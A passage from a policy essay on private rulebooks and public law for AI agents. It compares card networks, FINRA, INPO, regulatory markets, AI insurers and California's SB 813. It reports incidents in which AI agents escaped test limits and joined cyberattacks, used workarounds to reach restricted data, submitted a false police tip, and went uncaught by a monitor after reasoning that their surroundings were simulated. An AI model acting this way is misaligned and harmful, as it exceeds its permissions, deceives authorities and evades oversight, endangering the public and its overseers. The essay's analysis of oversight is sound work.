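A fine on the scale of Visa's, up to $1 million a month, would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. A better sanction would be to halt similar tests until an outside expert had checked the safeguards. But OpenAI controls its own models, so the only firms that could enforce a halt are those that supply its computers, and they would risk losing a very large customer.

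A contract can also make an investigation compulsory. Visa can require an approved investigator after a card-data breach, whereas OpenAI agreed the scope of its investigation with the investigators, who took no payment. They studied the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Nearly all their data came from a single week, although OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards since May. The Decoder reports that METR has called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigators.

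On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged cyberattacks. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A state can bring such a case whether or not the company has joined a network.

### The false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

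A rule against giving false information to public authorities would cover this case. The sponsor would again have been the developer. A penalty based on the damage would be close to zero, because no detective read the tip. If a detective had believed it, the victim might have been an innocent suspect who had no way of knowing that software wrote the accusation.

A rule requiring agent IDs would have done more good than a fine. Chan and colleagues describe an agent ID as a unique identifier for a particular running agent, with information such as who is responsible for it. If the form had required one, the website could have rejected the tip and reported it the same day instead of leaving it in the spam records for 81 days.

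A reporting deadline like Visa's three days might not have helped, because it starts only when somebody suspects a problem. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the same day it began reviewing past runs and saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents a week later, which was quick, but the earliest dated from April. A rulebook would therefore have to require companies to search their records regularly.

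Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the company's less serious cases into four types, including submitting sensitive forms and using workarounds to reach restricted data. Anthropic itself judges that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", whereas a card network would not let a merchant make that judgment about its own conduct.

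### Counting rare harms

Card networks can use dispute ratios because disputes happen often enough to measure. Serious harm by an agent may be so rare that a dangerous agent and a safe one have identical records.

Suppose a network wants to show that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. If p is the chance of harm in each task and the tasks are independent, then:

Chance of n tasks without harm = (1 − p)ⁿ

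An agent that causes harm at exactly the limit of 1 in 100,000 tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 tasks without harm, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that an agent is below the limit. That chance falls to 5% at about 300,000 tasks, which is therefore the number of clean tasks needed for 95% confidence. For any other limit, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate. If one harmful task occurs, the test has to reach about 474,000 tasks to give the same confidence for the 1 in 100,000 limit.

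These are minimums. If monitors detect only half of harmful tasks, the number of tasks needed rises from 300,000 to 600,000. The tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work, and the count restarts with each new version of the model. A provider with 10,000 tasks a month would need two and a half years to reach 300,000, by which time it would probably have changed models several times. If 100 such providers used the same model and pooled their records, they would need about nine days. But the pooled figure would describe the model and could miss a fault in one provider's software.

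A monthly threshold works badly at this scale. If the agents of the provider with 10,000 tasks a month are exactly at the limit, the provider has about a 10% chance of at least one harmful task in a given month, and a single one would make its measured rate ten times the limit. If its agents are ten times as dangerous as the limit allows, it still has a 37% chance of a month with no harmful tasks. The network would punish some acceptable providers and miss many dangerous ones. For serious harm, it would do better to investigate each incident and find the cause, as accident investigators do after a plane crash.

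The incident rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found its first three cybersecurity incidents, which comprised six runs, in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 1 run in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident and then searched 481 million transcripts, finding no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. Anthropic ran the larger search to find missed cases and did not present the result as a failure rate. But a provider that wanted to look safe could add millions of trivial tasks to its total, as dishonest merchants do with $1 sales.

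Automated monitoring can also fail in the cases that matter most. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that conclusion.

### An illustrative rulebook

A network for agents' conduct would need members with something to withhold, such as websites, software companies and hospitals that agree to check agents before letting them in. Its rules might look like this, with every number chosen only for illustration:

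1. Registration. A provider registers the person or company that answers for its agents, the model version behind each agent, and a sponsor. Each agent carries an ID. Developers also register tests in which agents could reach the live internet.
2. Incident reports. A provider tells the network and the injured party within 72 hours of suspecting serious harm, and searches a sample of its agents' logs every month. Anybody else may also report an incident.
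3. Thresholds. The network reviews any provider with at least 50 confirmed minor complaints in a month and more than one per 1,000 tasks. One confirmed case of serious harm starts an investigation.
4. Bond. The sponsor deposits $100,000, plus 75% of any client money the agents can move. Agents with access to medical records also need $5 million of insurance.
5. Suspension. The network can suspend an agent, a provider or a model version immediately for up to 14 days. A longer suspension needs the approval of an independent panel.
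6. Appeal. The network must give its reasons and evidence. Providers and injured people have 30 days to appeal to a panel that includes none of the provider's competitors.

Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent sends a patient's file to the wrong clinic. The second clinic sees the agent's ID and reports the error. The network investigates, the provider has to tell the patient, and the bond or insurance can pay her if she suffers a loss. This is better than a system in which she never finds out, but it depends on the recipient being honest. Someone who wanted to sell the file probably wouldn't report it.

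Reporting is also the rule providers have the most reason to break. Suppose an investigation costs a provider $200,000, and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. By Becker's formula, the fine for concealment has to be at least $2 million, which a start-up with a $100,000 bond cannot pay. The network could reduce penalties for providers that report promptly. Chan and colleagues point to aviation's confidential reporting systems as a model, but they think holding companies accountable for incidents will probably require some government action.

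Reports from outsiders bring the opposite problem, because a rival could use AI to write 50 convincing complaints in a few minutes. The network would have to verify who was complaining, which might deter an employee who wanted to expose her own company.

Registration could even mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that its certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal. An agent registry would attract the same kind of applicants unless its sponsors lost money when they vouched for bad ones.

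The power to suspend a model might be too dangerous to use. When Visa's rules force out one shop, its customers can go to another. But if an AI agent network suspended a model that 3,000 providers relied on, hospitals and businesses could lose working systems overnight, and two weeks without them might do more harm than the fault. This risk would make the network hesitate to suspend such a model, and the largest developers would know that. The network would need narrower sanctions, such as barring agents on that model from submitting forms or changing files until the developer had fixed the fault.

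Some researchers propose much more elaborate institutions. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes that separate bodies set the rules, carry out the work and judge the results, with agents forfeiting stakes for violations. Separating those roles would answer the complaint that card networks are rule-maker, judge and payee. But Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design runs on NetX's blockchain and token, though separating the roles requires neither. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) treat shared rules and penalties as a defining feature of any society of agents, and expect the platforms that host the agents to impose them. That would repeat the card networks' conflict of interest, since a platform earns money from the agents it polices.

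None of the six rules applies to a person who runs an open-weight model at home and never registers, unless their agent needs something from a member. Colluding agents could register, pay their bonds and never trigger a report. Members might also cheat, because a shop can make more sales by letting unregistered agents in.

A rulebook for one industry would avoid some of these problems. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if others recognize them, but tools for reviewing or reversing an agent's actions help even if few firms adopt them. A group of hospitals could require both IDs and these tools for every agent that handles patients' records. Hospitals could enforce the requirement because they control access to the records, and US law already requires them to tell patients about most leaks they discover. They would still need a sponsor that could pay for a large leak.

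## What a private rulebook needs from public law

A group of hospitals can turn away agents without IDs, but it takes a statute to make registration compulsory and to give legal recourse to patients whose files leak, since they have no contract with the network.

Private rules and public law can work together in several ways. Card networks write their own rules, which add to the minimum protections in consumer law, including Regulations E and Z. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, polices US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects US nuclear plants, which also need a licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A fourth arrangement, which is mainly a proposal, would have governments license private firms to regulate AI companies.

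| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks the rule-writer | Who must join | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment networks | The network's management, or member banks by vote | Mostly courts, after the fact | Nobody by law, but most shops need cards | The sponsor pays, and consumers keep legal rights against their banks |
| FINRA | FINRA | The SEC, which can change rules and overturn penalties | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Fines or expulsion; an industry fund replaces cash and securities missing from failed brokers |
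| INPO | INPO, with the plants' operators | The operators themselves; the federal agency regulates the plants separately | Nobody by law, but the operators' insurer requires it | Higher premiums, and the agency can close the plant |
| Licensed private regulators | Competing private firms, to meet public targets | The government, which can revoke licences | Every company the government names | The regulator fines the company, and may lose its own licence |

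### Brokers and nuclear plants

The law requires brokers to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so a broker that FINRA expels can't join a rival body instead. Congress thus created a bottleneck service. No existing service is a bottleneck for every AI agent, so a similar law might be the only way to create one.

In exchange, FINRA accepts much closer supervision than Visa does. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" any FINRA rule, according to a ruling described in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, whereas a shop on the MATCH list usually has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to remove it. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on evidence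 gathered in FINRA's own proceedings. Kennedy is not a neutral source, but an agent rulebook could address this objection by letting the reviewing agency collect new evidence.

INPO has no such legal power over its members. Nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The companies' chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, but the public doesn't see them.

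An operator would find it hard to leave INPO. Federal rules require every plant to carry property insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades. Federal law also makes all operators help pay for a serious accident at any reactor once the first layer of insurance runs out. Each operator can owe up to about $166 million for every reactor it runs, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant.

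INPO still needed the public agency behind it. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The owner made serious changes only after that. INPO told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives soon left.

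Copying INPO, the nuclear power industry's safety institute, is harder in industries whose members compete hard. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. The industry set one up there anyway. AI developers compete at least as hard as oil companies, and no law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI. A compulsory insurance pool would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety tests.

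### Regulatory markets, step by step

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the fourth arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits.
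3. It requires AI companies to buy regulation from one of them.
4. Each regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them.
5. The government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcome, and revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

Suppose the government allows shopping agents to exceed a user's spending limit in at most one of every 10,000 purchases. One regulator charges $50,000 a year to check every purchase automatically, and another charges $30,000 a year to test a sample each month. An agent provider can choose either regulator but must choose one. If the cheaper regulator's clients exceed users' spending limits too often, that regulator loses its licence.

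Clark and Hadfield want private regulators to compete on price and method while the government sets the required outcome. Public officials could then regulate agents without designing the tests themselves, but only if they can measure the outcome. Overspending is common enough to count, but disasters are rare, so a lenient regulator may have the same clean record as a strict one for years. Companies would then have a strong incentive to choose the lenient one.

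How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models these incentives with game theory, warns against paying them only for catching unsafe companies. Suppose a regulator spends $300,000 a year on a new test and earns a $1 million bounty for each violation it finds. If the test deters every violation, the regulator earns no bounties and loses $300,000 a year, so it drops the test. The paper recommends rewarding regulators all the time, except when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. That again requires a government able to find what the regulator missed.

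### What California enacted

The first version of California's Senate Bill 813 to address AI would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have given civil immunity for harms the AI caused. This was close to the bargain Ball proposed, in which developers accept private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits.

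A later draft weakened the protection to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The final version, which became law on 9 September 2026, drops the presumption too. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This helps injured people, but it removes the main reason for a developer to volunteer.

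The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A state agency has until the start of 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

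California will license these auditors, the private regulators in Clark and Hadfield's plan, but won't require any company to hire them, which leaves out the plan's third step. The auditors' findings could still matter if big customers or insurers ask for them.

### Insurers as rule-writers

An insurer can do some of a sponsor's work because it loses money when its client's agent causes a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in July 2025, pairs insurance with a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers track what goes wrong and can often make clients take precautions.

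A company that wants the certificate submits its policies and technical safeguards to an audit. Testers run thousands of simulated attacks on its agents every quarter, according to the auditing firm LRQA. They look for faults such as making up answers or obeying hidden instructions. The audit firm Schellman also assesses companies against the standard.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for jobs such as customer support, has obtained both AIUC-1 certification and insurance. LRQA calls the policy the first for AI voice agents, and lists the software companies UiPath and Intercom as other early adopters of the standard. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs says certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover. All three companies have business customers to reassure, so their adoption is little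 evidence of whether a careless provider would apply.

The security specialist Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, whose ratings were too generous before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies.

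AIUC's incentive to refuse risky agents depends on its share of the losses. Suppose certifying a risky agent earns $60,000 in fees and adds $200,000 to expected claims. A certifier that also insures the agent and pays all the claims would refuse. If other insurers pay 90% of them, the certifier's expected cost is $20,000, and it gains $40,000 by certifying the agent. An agent rulebook that accepts insurance in place of a sponsor should therefore require the certifier to keep a substantial share of the risk.

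### How much power Congress can hand over

Visa can expel a merchant under its contracts, without any power from Congress. If Congress required every agent provider to join a private network, that network would face a constitutional limit called the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Courts now generally ask whether a public agency keeps control over the private body.

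Alpine Securities, a brokerage, used this doctrine against FINRA. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA later concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it.

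In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a brokerage, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Otherwise, the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. Since a brokerage can't operate without FINRA membership, Alpine might have closed before it could win its case. The ruling was narrow and did not decide whether FINRA's wider powers are constitutional, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

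The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, FINRA proposed that same day that the SEC be required to review any expulsion before it takes effect. In 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit, holding that FINRA is a private organization and sufficiently subordinate to the SEC. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

Courts disagree more sharply about horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of safety and doping rules for thoroughbred racing, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One appeals court upheld this arrangement in December 2025 because the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025).

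In June, another court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. It held that reviewing a penalty afterwards does not give the FTC real control over investigations, searches and fines. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* explains that the court distinguished FINRA because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and cancel its registration. The *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) shows that opponents of the racing law had asked the Supreme Court in May to review the December decision.

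If Congress wanted a compulsory agent network, FINRA would be the safest model. An agency would need power to rewrite the network's rules, enforce them directly and review expulsions before they take effect. That review takes time, and a network may have to stop a dangerous agent within minutes. The Alpine ruling concerned expulsion, so it might still allow a short emergency suspension. But the Fifth Circuit's reasoning could cast doubt on even that unless the agency had control from the start.

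### The case for starting privately, and against

The best argument for starting with private rules is that they can exist while legislatures are still deciding on definitions. Visa released its rules for agents in April 2026, nearly two years before California's agency must finish deciding who is qualified to assess an AI system. The people who run agents also know more than most officials about how agents fail, and contracts apply across borders more easily than statutes.

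Lawmakers can also adopt private rules that have already been tested. In 2009, for example, Nevada required businesses that accept cards to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard.

People harmed by agents may have no contract with anyone in the network. A private rulebook can still give them rights, as Mastercard did when it required adult sites to hear complaints from people shown in videos. But the network can withdraw those rights at any time, and companies outside the network owe victims nothing under its rules.

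Companies can also leave, so a voluntary network can't hold them to rules that cost them more than membership is worth. Suppose membership of an agent network brings a provider $500,000 a year in extra business, and a new safety rule would cost it $700,000. The provider would resign, even if the rule would save other people $5 million.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, has a similar concern about payments. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warns that firms' private incentives to deploy AI agents might not take account of harm to others, such as more payment fraud. For example, if an agent saves a bank $5 million but causes $8 million of fraud, of which the bank bears $2 million, the bank gains $3 million while society as a whole loses $3 million. The committee saw little evidence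 that financial firms were yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but it asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

The argument for speed is strong when the injured person is a network member's customer, as most defrauded cardholders are. It is much weaker for leaked medical files and break-ins. In those cases, a statute could leave the technical rules to private bodies but give victims a right to compensation, require companies to report serious incidents, and require developers to carry insurance whether or not they join a network.

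### What public bodies are doing now

Public authorities are already using older laws against AI developers. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on the state's ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

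California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is true, voluntary reporting left out about two-thirds of the incidents. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the penalties would total $3.5 million. A court order to change its practices could therefore matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

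The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in October 2026. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which doesn't depend on whether a company has joined a network.

Congress has not yet settled on a federal system. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. It would let private evaluators assess AI models without a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Unlicensed evaluators could start work sooner than California's, but a developer could hire the most lenient one, and the government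 would have no licence to revoke. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.
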